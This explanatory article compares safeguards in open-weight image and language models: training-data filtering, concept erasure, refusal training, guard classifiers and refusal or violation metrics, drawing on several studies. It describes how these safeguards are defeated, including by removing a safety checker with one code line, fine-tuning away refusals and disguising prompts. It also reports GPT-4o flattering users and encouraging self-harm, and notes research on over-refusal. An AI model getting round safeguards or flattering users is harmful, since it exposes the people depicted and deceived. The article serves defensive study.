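# Safety guardrails in open-weight image and language models, and how to compare them

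## Open-weight image and language models and the harms they are tested for

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Open-weight language models write text, and open-weight image models create or alter pictures. Both kinds can produce material that harms people, and many developers try to prevent this with safeguards, also called guardrails. They may train a model further so that it declines certain requests, remove certain pictures from the training data, or add a separate program that checks requests and outputs. Researchers test safeguards by sending a model harmful requests and recording its responses. The harms they test for include sexual images of real people and disinformation.

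### Weights, and what publishing them allows

Image and language models are both neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of small processing units. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output misses its target, and what the model can do afterwards depends on the resulting weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, distinguishes a model from a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. A filter that blocks harmful requests or outputs is usually part of the system, and a person who downloads a model's weights decides what system, if any, to use with them.

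Companies offer different degrees of access to their models. Midjourney offers its image generator only through its own application. Anthropic lets customers' programs send requests to its Claude models through an application programming interface (API), and OpenAI has also let customers train GPT-5 further through its API. In each case, the weights stay on computers that the company controls, and these computers process every request. The company can check who its customers are, watch for abuse, close an account or change the model at any time. Users can download the weights of Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, and the developers cannot track what users do with those copies.

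Most such releases leave out the training data and training code, which is why "open-weight" is a more accurate term than "open source". The omission also makes safeguards harder to study. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that developers often don't document how much data they filtered out.

Publishing weights still has benefits. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, point out that users can keep sensitive data on their premises, run a model without an internet connection, and adapt it to languages the large companies neglect. Outside researchers can also examine the model itself instead of relying on the developer's claims. But the same privacy that protects a clinic's records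 also prevents the developer from seeing an abuser's requests.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, can adapt a model to legal drafting or a minority language, but it can also undo safety training. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards. They judge that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make the work laborious. Changing the weights so that safeguards weaken or disappear is called tampering. Bypassing an external filter takes even less effort, since the user can simply not run it.

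A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served only from its own computers. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI returned to the previous one. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August and which, according to Casper and colleagues, is downloaded over three million times a month. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can delete a listing, which deters casual users but does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

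### From prompt to text, and from prompt to picture

A prompt is what the user supplies: a question, an instruction, a description of a picture. A language model works on it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them. From the tokens so far the model computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The program draws one, appends it to the text, and the calculation starts again. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

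P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Training sets the model's weights, of which OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion, to make the texts in the training data as probable as possible. A high probability therefore means that a text is typical, not that it is true. The calculation does not compare text with the world, and a false news report is in principle no harder to generate than an accurate one. A refusal is also text, and later training can make it the likely continuation of a harmful request.

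Most image generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them, and their training begins with the spoiling of pictures. To a computer a picture is a long list of numbers, about 3.1 million for a colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The training program adds random noise to these numbers in many small steps, often a thousand, until nothing recognisable remains. Because the noise follows the bell curve, one formula gives the state of the picture at any step t:

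xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the clean picture and ε is the noise. As t grows, ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so xₜ contains less of the picture and more noise. A network takes xₜ and the step number as input and estimates ε, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error of that estimate. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network's estimates to remove a little noise at each step.

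A second network, called a text encoder, turns the prompt into lists of numbers. During training, the denoising network receives each noisy picture with its encoded caption and learns which noise to remove so that the result matches the caption. Making a picture from words alone is called text-to-image generation. The procedure produces a picture whatever the prompt, and it has no equivalent of a language model's written refusal.

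Image-editing models take a picture from the user along with a text instruction. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Black Forest Labs that both generates pictures from text and edits existing ones. The model learns p(x | y, c), the probability of an output picture x given a supplied picture y and an instruction c. If y is empty, the model generates a picture from the text alone. The instruction may change one detail, such as the colour of a car, or place the same person in an entirely new scene. One of the developers' main aims was to keep that person recognisable through a series of edits, and they measured this by using a face-recognition network to compare pictures from before and after an edit. More open-weight editors have since been released, and the benchmark *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026) compares several of them, including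 Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, FireRed-Image-Edit-1.1 and LongCat-Image-Edit. People want a photo editor to preserve faces, but this ability also puts the person in the photograph at risk.

### The harms

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. A European Union ban on AI systems that produce such material has applied since 2 December 2026, as announced in the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban's wording, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), is close to this definition. It covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Britain has new offences aimed at the tools themselves, and the Home Office's *Making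 or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on these offences.

Whether an image is NCII depends partly on facts the image doesn't show, such as whether the person exists, whether others would recognise her, and whether she consented. A nude picture of an invented adult is not NCII, though an image model makes it by the same means. Researchers therefore often measure what they can see. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied which open video models people use for sexual deepfakes by counting all sexual content, assuming that it tracks the non-consensual kind. That seems reasonable for finding out which tools abusers favour, but it is a weaker basis for judging how well a given model protects real people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, of whom 2.2 per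 cent said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The targets are overwhelmingly women and girls.

AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children generated or altered with an AI model. The definition in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, the international association of reporting hotlines, covers both manipulated images of real children and wholly synthetic ones, so the term does not require an identifiable victim. Consent is irrelevant, and labeling an image as synthetic does not remove the harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making this material.

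Disinformation is false material that someone makes or spreads to deceive people, and a disinformation request asks a model to produce such material as text or pictures. Purpose matters for these requests, as consent does for intimate images, but the prompt may not reveal it, since a novelist and a propagandist can send the same one. There is some evidence that AI-written persuasion works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions moved by 17 percentage points after they talked with AI systems, compared with 9 after they talked with other people. As of early 2026, evidence from outside the laboratory consisted of documented cases and did not show widespread use. Tse and colleagues stress that while a company can mark everything its service generates as AI-made, someone running a downloaded open-weight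 model can leave the mark out or remove it.

The harms a model can produce depend partly on its type. A language model that outputs only text cannot make intimate or abusive pictures, though it can write sexual text about a real person, which the definition of NCII does not cover. A text-to-image model can depict a real person only if its weights already encode some of that person's likeness, as they may for a celebrity, or if a user adds the likeness by fine-tuning. An editing model may need only one photograph. Disinformation is the harm all three share. A language model can write a false report, a text-to-image model can generate a photograph of an event that never happened, and an editing model can add a real politician to that photograph. Some commercial products combine a language model with an image generator, which makes these distinctions less clear.

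### The release of Stable Diffusion

In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a text-to-image model that could produce roughly photorealistic pictures from short prompts, and kept it behind an API. According to Kamachee and colleagues, OpenAI reported that it filtered sexual material out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and the names of celebrities, checked the generated images, and could suspend registered users. On 22 August Stability AI published Stable Diffusion. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, wrote that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing." The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so anyone with a strong enough graphics card could run it at home. Tse and colleagues argue that the cost of running and fine-tuning the largest language models, by contrast, still mostly limits the danger to well-resourced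 actors.

Stability AI's announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, mentions a licence that makes users responsible for ethical and lawful use. It also mentions a safety classifier, "included by default" in the software, that was meant to remove "outputs that may not be desired by the model user" and whose parameters "can be readily adjusted". Such a filter can spare users images they don't want to see, but it cannot protect a third person from a user who wants the picture, because that user can switch it off. Kamachee and colleagues found no report that Stability AI had tested the model for this kind of abuse. Stability AI had trained the model on LAION-5B, a collection of web images that contained a substantial amount of sexual material, including some CSAM.

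Early abuse mostly targeted celebrities. DreamBooth, a technique that teaches an image model one person's appearance from three to five photographs, appeared in September 2022. Inpainting tools, which redraw a chosen region of a picture, could alter an ordinary snapshot. With these tools, a person's social media photos were enough to make abusive images of them. A year later, 34 providers of synthetic intimate imagery drew over 24 million unique visitors in a single month, according to a count by the research firm Graphika that Kamachee and colleagues cite.

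Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful use of DALL-E 2 on any scale to make intimate images of particular people, and they attribute the difference to the developers' choices. The contrast is suggestive, but it can't isolate the effect of any one choice, because the two releases differed in training data, filters and who could see what users were doing. Misuse of a closed service may also be recorded mainly in logs that outsiders cannot read. Still, the episode gives reason to doubt that an image model is safeguarded merely because it comes with a filter. Some later developers focused on training instead. Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and Batifol and colleagues report safety training meant to keep FLUX.1 Kontext from producing NCII and CSAM.

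Language models, meanwhile, were mostly trained to decline harmful requests. Suppose a language model declines seven of ten requests for a false news story and writes three convincing ones. An image model given ten requests for a matching false photograph declines none and returns ten pictures, only two of them convincing. The language model refuses more often, but the image model produces fewer harmful results, perhaps only because it draws badly. It is therefore unclear what it would mean to call one model better guarded than another when one writes and the other draws.

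## Where safeguards sit in each kind of model

A safeguard sits either in a model's weights or in the software around them. Developers train model-level safeguards into the weights by choosing the training data or by training the model further, so these safeguards come with every download. An external filter is separate software that checks requests or outputs, and it runs only if the user chooses to run it.

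### Filtering the training data

A developer who doesn't want an image generator to draw naked bodies can leave pictures of them out of the captioned training data before training begins. Nobody can sort billions of pictures by hand, so the developer uses a classifier, a smaller network that recognises one type of content, to score each picture, and discards everything above a chosen score.

Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which came out in November 2022, three months after the original. Its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes training pictures from LAION-5B, the same web collection as before, "further filtered to remove adult content" with LAION's own classifier. Microsoft reproduces a model card for one variant that lists the cut-off as an unsafe score of 0.1, with the remark "conservative". At that setting, the filter removed any picture that the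 classifier gave at least a one-in-ten chance of being unsafe.

A cut-off this strict also removes many innocent pictures. A few weeks later, Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Version 2.0 was good at architecture and landscapes, but users had to work harder to get decent images of people. For version 2.1, the company loosened the filter, while still removing adult content, and trained version 2.0 further on the larger dataset.

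Users also complained that prompts naming celebrities or living artists no longer worked as they had. Fortune (2022) reported that Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, attributed only the loss of explicit content to the cleaned data, and the other losses to the way the new version encoded text. Version 2.0 changed at least two things, the training data and the text encoder (now OpenCLIP), so it is harder to tell what the filter did.

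According to The Decoder, Mostaque defended the filter by saying that no critic could explain why anyone should publish a model containing both explicit content and images of children. Image generators can combine things they learned from separate pictures, so removing one of the two is meant to prevent the combination. He also told critics they could fine-tune explicit content back in.

### Stable Diffusion on CivitAI

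CivitAI is a website where people share fine-tuned image models and the pictures they make with them. In a study first published in late 2025, Kamachee and colleagues used it to compare three generations of Stable Diffusion: the 1.x versions, the filtered 2.x versions, and SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023. They searched for three explicit terms for each generation and added up the results, then counted the fine-tuned models with explicit tags.

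| | 1.x | 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit search results | 179,345 or more | 128 | 300,000 or more |
| Explicit fine-tuned models | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Explicit models per harmless model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The 1.x total is a minimum because CivitAI displays at most 100,000 results for a search, and one of the searches exceeded that.

The bottom row makes the success of filtering much less clear than the top two rows suggest. Dividing the number of explicit models by the ratio gives the number of harmless ones, which is about 75,700 for 1.x and 930 for 2.x. People therefore made about 80 times fewer harmless models from 2.x than from 1.x, and roughly 200 times fewer explicit ones. If 2.x was unpopular for reasons unrelated to the filter, explicit models would have fallen by a factor of 80 anyway, and the filter would account for only the remaining factor of about 2.5.

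That reading probably understates the filter's effect, because the filter may itself have driven users away. Kamachee and colleagues quote one Reddit user saying people had abandoned 2.0 because it couldn't generate explicit content, and people who wanted ordinary portraits had reason to leave too. But the new encoder and the loss of artists' styles may also have driven users away. Usage counts don't show how much each cause contributed to 2.0's unpopularity, so the filter's effect could lie almost anywhere between the two factors.

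Explicit use returned with SDXL, and Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI had resumed training on explicit pictures. The SDXL technical report gives no details on this, so their inference rests largely on the usage figures. Those figures therefore can't also confirm that training data drives usage. The researchers call the pattern a strong association and allow that changes in architecture or community preferences may have contributed.

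### How unsafe training pictures affect outputs

A better test is to train the same model several times and change only the training pictures. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) did this in *No Safe Dose* with a text-to-image model of 1.2 billion parameters. (Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX models and supplied some of the computing.) A classifier labelled about eight million pictures as safe or unsafe, using nine unsafe categories that included nudity, violence, hate and weapons. The researchers then built training sets with different shares of unsafe pictures. Each trained model generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts chosen to elicit unsafe content.

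With no unsafe pictures in training, 16.6 per cent of the outputs were unsafe. That share rose to 20.6 per cent when 1.2 per cent of the training pictures were unsafe, to 25.5 at 5 per cent, and to 26.4 at 9.6 per cent. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, around 1 per cent of every model's outputs were unsafe, so a developer who tested only ordinary requests would not see the effect of unsafe training pictures.

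The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a set of one million instead of eight million, unsafe outputs rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent. Training for twice as long on the same mixture changed almost nothing. Filtering did not measurably lower standard scores of image quality, although Stable Diffusion 2.0 had trouble depicting people after its training data was filtered. This is probably because the filters differed in strictness. Friedrich and colleagues removed 1.2 per cent of the pictures for their main comparison, whereas Stability AI's cut-off removed enough safe pictures to substantially reduce the number showing people.

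Unsafe pictures that the classifier missed seem to explain only part of the 16.6 per cent that remained after filtering. When the researchers kept only pictures that four different classifiers all judged safe, which removed another 14.7 per cent of the set, the rate fell only to 13.6 per cent. The training pictures had come from other image generators, but that does not seem to explain the rest, because the rate rose to 23.1 per cent when the researchers used real photographs and other web images, filtered by the original classifier. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model assembles unsafe scenes out of individually safe pictures. If they are right, the ability to combine, which Mostaque gave as a reason for filtering, also limits what filtering can achieve.

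Filtering limits some categories more than others. Nudity and sexual content rose with the share of unsafe training pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean that the two always rose together), while hate and self-harm showed no significant relationship. This makes sense because a model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, but it can build a humiliating scene from ordinary people and places. Friedrich and colleagues did not test it, but by the same reasoning filtering should help against intimate imagery and do little against disinformation, because a false photograph of a politician being arrested contains nothing that a developer would think to remove.

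The text encoder also affected how many outputs were unsafe. With a standard encoder called CLIP and filtered pictures, 14.7 per cent of outputs were unsafe. With SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe associations, 9.6 per cent were. Developers have to choose the encoder early because it is difficult to swap once the main training has begun.

Even harmless further training eroded the benefit. When the researchers fine-tuned each model on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated safe, the cleanest model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent. They suspect that more realistic pictures simply cross the classifiers' thresholds more often. They also found that the unsafe share of outputs rose by about six percentage points a year among 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and the same effect may explain that rise.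 Nudity stayed flat over that period, as one would expect if developers filtered for nudity and not much else.

The direction of these results is more reliable than the percentages. The four classifiers gave rates from 9.2 to 19.3 per cent for the model trained on filtered pictures, but all four ranked the full-sized training sets in the same order. The study did not measure NCII or CSAM, which the researchers could not legally train or evaluate on.

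### Suppressing a concept after training

If the weights already encode unwanted content, a developer can try to suppress it with further training, which researchers call unlearning or concept erasure. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods. One of them, concept ablation, pairs the unwanted concept with a harmless "anchor" and fine-tunes the model until requests for the unwanted concept produce the same kind of picture as requests for the anchor. Another method alters the layers that relate one part of a picture to another. Both can damage harmless concepts that resemble the unwanted one. For example, a model that has unlearned nudity may also get worse at depicting swimwear or classical sculpture.

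Suppression tends to be incomplete, partly because a concept is broader than any word for it. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) addresses this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on varied sets of prompts instead of a single keyword. On a benchmark of 4,703 images, this cut detections of nudity by 44 per cent for one existing method and 52 per cent for another. For a third, already strong method, detections fell from 39 to 26.

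A diffusion model's output also depends on chance, because the model starts from random noise. The same prompt may give a clothed figure from one starting point and a nude from the next. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) therefore tested each of ten methods on 100 prompts with 20 starting points per prompt, and people labelled the 2,000 images from each method. Testing one image per prompt would make the model look safer than it is, since a user at home can keep generating until one image is unsafe.

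### Checks on the prompt, the process and the picture

Once the weights are final, any additional protection has to come from software around the model. Usually, one classifier checks the prompt before generation and another checks the finished picture. Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker examines finished pictures for sexual content. NudeNet, a program that detects nudity and body parts, is also common at this stage. These programs closely resemble the LAION classifier that filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, but they leave the weights unchanged because they run on finished pictures instead of training data.

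The usual arrangement has drawbacks even for a company that controls it. The picture check runs only after all the computation for generating the picture is done, and a flagged request can only be refused. InGuard, which a team at Alibaba published in September 2026, moves the checks inside the generation process.

The text encoder has to turn every prompt into lists of numbers anyway. InGuard feeds these to a small network that grades the prompt as unsafe, risky or benign. An unsafe prompt stops there and a benign one goes ahead. For a risky prompt, InGuard edits the numbers. Wang and colleagues encoded 34 terms for nudity, gore and certain cartoon characters, and treat the results as directions to avoid. For each word of the prompt, the program computes a version p̂ with those directions removed and mixes it with the original p:

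p̃ = (1 − γ) · p + γ · p̂

γ ranges from 0 to 1 and is larger for words that seem to contribute more to the risk. The generator then uses p̃ instead of p.

The remaining check takes place partway through generation. The models in the study use flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which training treats the way from noise to picture as a straight line. If xₜ is the half-made picture at time t, with t running from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture, and v is the network's current estimate of the direction of travel, then the finished picture should be near

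x̂₁ = xₜ + (1 − t) · v

A classifier inspects this forecast a little before or at the halfway point and stops the process if it detects unsafe content.

Wang and colleagues tested InGuard on five open-weight models with 10,000 prompts, some harmless and the rest asking for pornography, gore or the protected characters. Without a guard, 44 to 57 per cent of requests ended safely, compared with 97.9 to 98.8 per cent with InGuard and 97.0 to 98.8 per cent with the conventional pair of classifiers. InGuard's main advantage over the classifiers was that it interfered with fewer harmless requests. It blocked or noticeably altered 2.6 to 4.5 per cent of them, while the classifiers blocked 9.3 to 10.6 per cent.

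The safety rate counts a blocked request as safe, so a program that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. InGuard turned dangerous requests into harmless pictures less often than the headline figure suggests. Editing the numbers that represent the prompt made 67.6 per cent of originally unsafe pictures safe on FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, but only 29.9 per cent on HunyuanImage-2.1, and blocking handled much of the rest. The classifiers were also trained on prompts produced in the same way as the test prompts. Users who disguise their requests may get past InGuard more often, and Wang and colleagues list resistance to such rewording as future work.

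InGuard leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so a company running an image service can add the checks without retraining the generator. Someone who downloads the generator without InGuard gets the unguarded model.

### Safeguards in a language model

Developers of language models can also filter training data, for similar reasons. According to Casper and colleagues, models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long initial phase in which they process trillions of tokens. A model whose training data excluded certain laboratory methods should be of little help with them. Tse and colleagues count filtering among the most durable defences for an open-weight release, but point out that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied later, for example through a document search. Image editors have a similar problem, since the user supplies the photograph of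 the victim's face and filtering the training data cannot prevent that.

Filtering training data does little to prevent written disinformation. Writing a false report takes no more skill than writing an accurate one, so a developer can't remove that skill without ruining the model. Much of the protection therefore has to come from refusal training.

In its simplest form, refusal training is ordinary fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with written refusals. If x is the request and y₁, …, yₙ are the tokens of the refusal, the training program adjusts the weights to reduce

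L = − Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only the refusal, so the model learns to produce refusals and not the requests. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. *Steering to Say No* (2026) names both techniques as ways to strengthen refusal, and cites a growing literature on over-refusal, in which models also decline harmless requests. Both techniques change which response is likely without deleting what the model learned in pretraining, so the model may still have the knowledge needed to answer a request it refuses.

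Whether a model refuses can depend on whether the harmful content is in words or in an image. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text and answer in text. Five of the ten refused more than 90 per cent of harmful written requests, whatever picture came with them. When the written request was neutral and only the photograph was harmful, refusal rates ranged from 10 to 93 per cent. They rose to between 61 and 100 per cent when the picture contained harmful words. Written words seem to trigger refusals more reliably than images do. Adding a harmful image can also make a model less likely to refuse a harmful written request. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7 per cent of harmful requests in text alone and 76.9 per cent when a harmful image accompanied them.

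Two other safeguards lie outside the weights. A system prompt is text that the operator of a service places before the user's message, often with instructions about what to decline. It affects the model only while it is present, and users who run the model on their own computer decide what it contains. A guard model is a separate model, such as Llama Guard, that classifies requests or answers as safe or unsafe. One of the four classifiers Friedrich and colleagues used was a version of Llama Guard that accepts pictures. A guard model does for text roughly what Stable Diffusion's checker does for pictures, and a user can leave it out just as easily.

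### A refusal, or a different picture

A language model can decline in words, but a plain diffusion model always returns a picture, so a safeguard in its weights can only change what the picture shows. A model trained without nudity may return a clothed or malformed body. After concept ablation, the model draws the anchor concept in place of the removed one. Wang and colleagues show examples in which InGuard added clothing to a figure and turned a gory scene into a medical one. An error message comes from a filter outside the model. Users can't tell from the picture alone whether a safeguard was involved, because a model that is poor at following instructions might also return a clothed figure for an explicit request.

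Some newer models blur this contrast by generating text and pictures with the same network. Janus-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, treats both as sequences of tokens and can answer a request with either. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained it to respond to requests for certain pictures with a written refusal, using feet as a harmless stand-in for unsafe content. But when the request used a rare expression for feet, only one of the trained models ever refused. The researchers could also force the model to draw instead of answering in words, as can anyone who runs the weights.

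### After the download

| Safeguard | Kind of model | Where it sits | After a download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Both | Weights | Remains |
| Concept suppression | Image | Weights | Remains |
| Safety-trained text encoder | Image | Encoder's weights | Remains |
| Refusal training | Language | Weights | Remains |
| System prompt | Language | Text added at each use | User decides |
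| Prompt classifier or guard model | Both | Separate software | User decides |
| Checks during generation (InGuard) | Image | Software attached to the generator | User decides |
| Check on the finished picture | Image | Separate software | User decides |

Users can remove Stable Diffusion's safety checker by changing one line of the code that runs the model, as Kamachee and colleagues note. Safeguards in the weights take more effort to remove, and how much more depends on the safeguard. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) write in *DETER* that a user can rapidly reverse unlearning in a language model, while filtered pretraining takes longer to undo. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether filtered pretraining has even that advantage.

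Kamachee and colleagues checked for these safeguards in the English-language documentation of ten popular families of open video generators, each with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. They found no mention of unlearning or other safety training after the main training, or of staged release, in which a developer watches how people use a model before publishing its weights. The only mention of filtering explicit training data was one sentence about Alibaba's Wan2.x. Only NVIDIA's Cosmos had documented testing for sexual content. Half of the licences prohibited NCII, in passages ranging from one sentence to two sections. The researchers found none of these safeguards documented for LTX-Video, SeedVR2 or Mochi 1.

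Developers' disclosures were a poor guide to how people used the models. Wan2.x, whose developer included a sentence about filtering, accounted for 62 per cent of the explicit video models on CivitAI and an archive of it, against 41 per cent of the harmless ones. Mochi 1, whose developer disclosed nothing, accounted for 0.7 per cent of the explicit models and 13.6 per cent of the harmless ones. Its developer may have filtered the data without mentioning it, or the model may have been unsuited to explicit video for some other reason. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers for details. Only CogVideoX's developers replied, saying briefly that they had filtered explicit material and tested for it, but not how.

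## What a test counts: refusals, failed attempts and violations

A harmful request to a model can end in three ways. In a refusal, the model or its filter declines. In a violation, the output contains the harmful content the user asked for. In a failed attempt, the model returns something that is neither, such as a picture too garbled to deceive anyone. If a test consists of N harmful requests that end in R refusals, F failed attempts and V violations, then R + F + V = N, and

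refusal rate = R / N

violation rate = V / N

In the earlier examples, the language model declined seven of ten requests for a false news story. Its refusal rate was 70 per cent and its violation rate 30 per cent. The image model declined none of its ten requests but drew only two convincing photographs, so its refusal rate was zero and its violation rate 20 per cent. Its other eight pictures were failed attempts, which count as neither refusals nor violations, and so neither rate can be worked out from the other.

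Both rates divide by all requests. A tester could instead divide the violations by the requests that got past any refusal, which gives 100 per cent for the language model and 20 for the image model. That figure is one of two factors in the violation rate:

violation rate = (1 − refusal rate) × (violations / requests not refused)

A safeguard that refuses requests lowers the first factor. The second depends partly on skill, since a model that draws badly fails at many requests, and partly on safeguards that change the picture without refusing the request, such as filtered training data. The violation rate alone doesn't show which of these causes lowered it.

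The violation rate also depends on how many tries each prompt gets. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues), a benchmark of 6,432 harmful prompts for image models, generates two pictures per prompt and counts a violation if either is harmful. If each picture independently has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful, this rule gives a rate of 1 − 0.7² = 51 per cent, while counting each picture separately gives 30 per cent.

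### Sony AI's test of 14 image models

In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), Hoag, Modas and colleagues at Sony AI counted refusals, failed attempts and violations for 14 text-to-image models. They studied intellectual property, not intimate imagery or disinformation, but the same outcomes can be counted for those, and part of their test concerns the likenesses of real people.

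The researchers chose 201 celebrities, superheroes and villains, other cartoon characters, video-game characters and company logos, and wrote nine prompts for each. Three prompts gave the name, two of them with a description, and the other six described the appearance without the name. In March 2026 the researchers gave all 1,809 prompts to three open-weight models on their own computers and to eleven proprietary models through APIs. They recorded a refusal when an API returned a content-moderation error. They then used a vision-language model to judge whether each returned picture showed a recognisable person, character or logo.

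| Model | Access | Refused (%) | Recognisable (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Open-weight | 0 | 34 | 66 |
| PixArt-Sigma | Open-weight | 0 | 35 | 65 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Open-weight | 0 | 44 | 56 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | API | 1 | 41 | 58 |
| Stable Image Core | API | 1 | 42 | 57 |
| Stable Image Ultra | API | 1 | 38 | 61 |
| Imagen 4 | API | 5 | 49 | 46 |
| Imagen 3 | API | 6 | 44 | 50 |
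| DALL·E 3 | API | 11 | 18 | 71 |
| Nano Banana | API | 11 | 45 | 44 |
| GPT Image 1 | API | 16 | 40 | 44 |
| Gen-4 Image | API | 31 | 19 | 50 |
| Nova Canvas | API | 37 | 14 | 49 |
| Titan Image G2 | API | 50 | 17 | 33 |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two. The open-weight models refused nothing, as expected of image generators without a filter. Stability AI's three API models refused almost nothing, and their results look similar to those of its open-weight model.

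The three models that refused most, from Runway and Amazon, also produced little recognisable content. The figures for Amazon's Titan Image G2 suggest that its refusals were the reason. Titan refused half of the requests and produced recognisable content for 17 per cent, or about a third of those it did not refuse. That is the same share as for the unguarded FLUX.1-dev. The comparison is rough, because the requests that passed Titan's filter were a different mixture, with many more logos. Hoag and colleagues point out that measuring the effect properly would require switching a model's safeguards on and off.

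DALL·E 3 doesn't fit the pattern. It refused as often as Google's Nano Banana but produced recognisable content less than half as often, and 71 per cent of its results were failed attempts. OpenAI's documentation lists prompt rewriting among DALL·E 3's safety measures. If the service rewrites a prompt to remove the reference to a particular character, the user gets an ordinary picture and no error message. This safeguard may therefore have caused some of the failed attempts, which the refusal rate doesn't count.

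Titan, Nova Canvas and Gen-4 Image refused about 80 per cent of prompts with names, and most of the ones they let through concerned logos. They refused descriptions without names far less often. These models seem to combine a list of forbidden names with some check on the picture, though the error codes don't show which check stopped a request, or why. Nano Banana had no content-moderation code, so the researchers counted its "unknown" errors instead. Researchers who test a model through an API must therefore partly infer even refusals, the easiest of the three outcomes to recognise.

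### Few likenesses, and few refusals

Requests for celebrities had the second-lowest refusal rate of the five categories and by far the lowest rate of recognisable results. When the prompt described a celebrity without naming them, the 14 models on average refused 4 to 6 per cent of requests and returned a recognisable likeness for 7 or 8 per cent. Nearly all the other requests resulted in failed attempts.

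A low violation rate for celebrities may reflect how hard it is to identify a real person by description, rather than how well developers protect them. FLUX.1-dev refused nothing, but descriptions of up to sixty words produced a recognisable superhero 59 per cent of the time and a recognisable celebrity 4 per cent of the time. A superhero's costume is nearly unique and easy to describe, whereas dark hair and a strong jaw fit many men. Hoag and colleagues acknowledge that some of their descriptions of celebrities were generic. They also allow that developers may have removed celebrities from the training data or made the model unlearn their faces, which the test can't rule out.

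Their sample pictures show the same contrast on a small scale. Of 56 requests for Wonder Woman, the models refused 15 and drew her in 40, leaving one failed attempt. Of 56 requests for the actor Daniel Craig, they refused 7 and produced his likeness in 19, leaving 30 failed attempts. Refusals therefore prevented nearly all of the missing Wonder Woman pictures, while most of the missing pictures of Craig were failed attempts. Such failures offer little protection once a user supplies a photograph or fine-tunes the model on a face.

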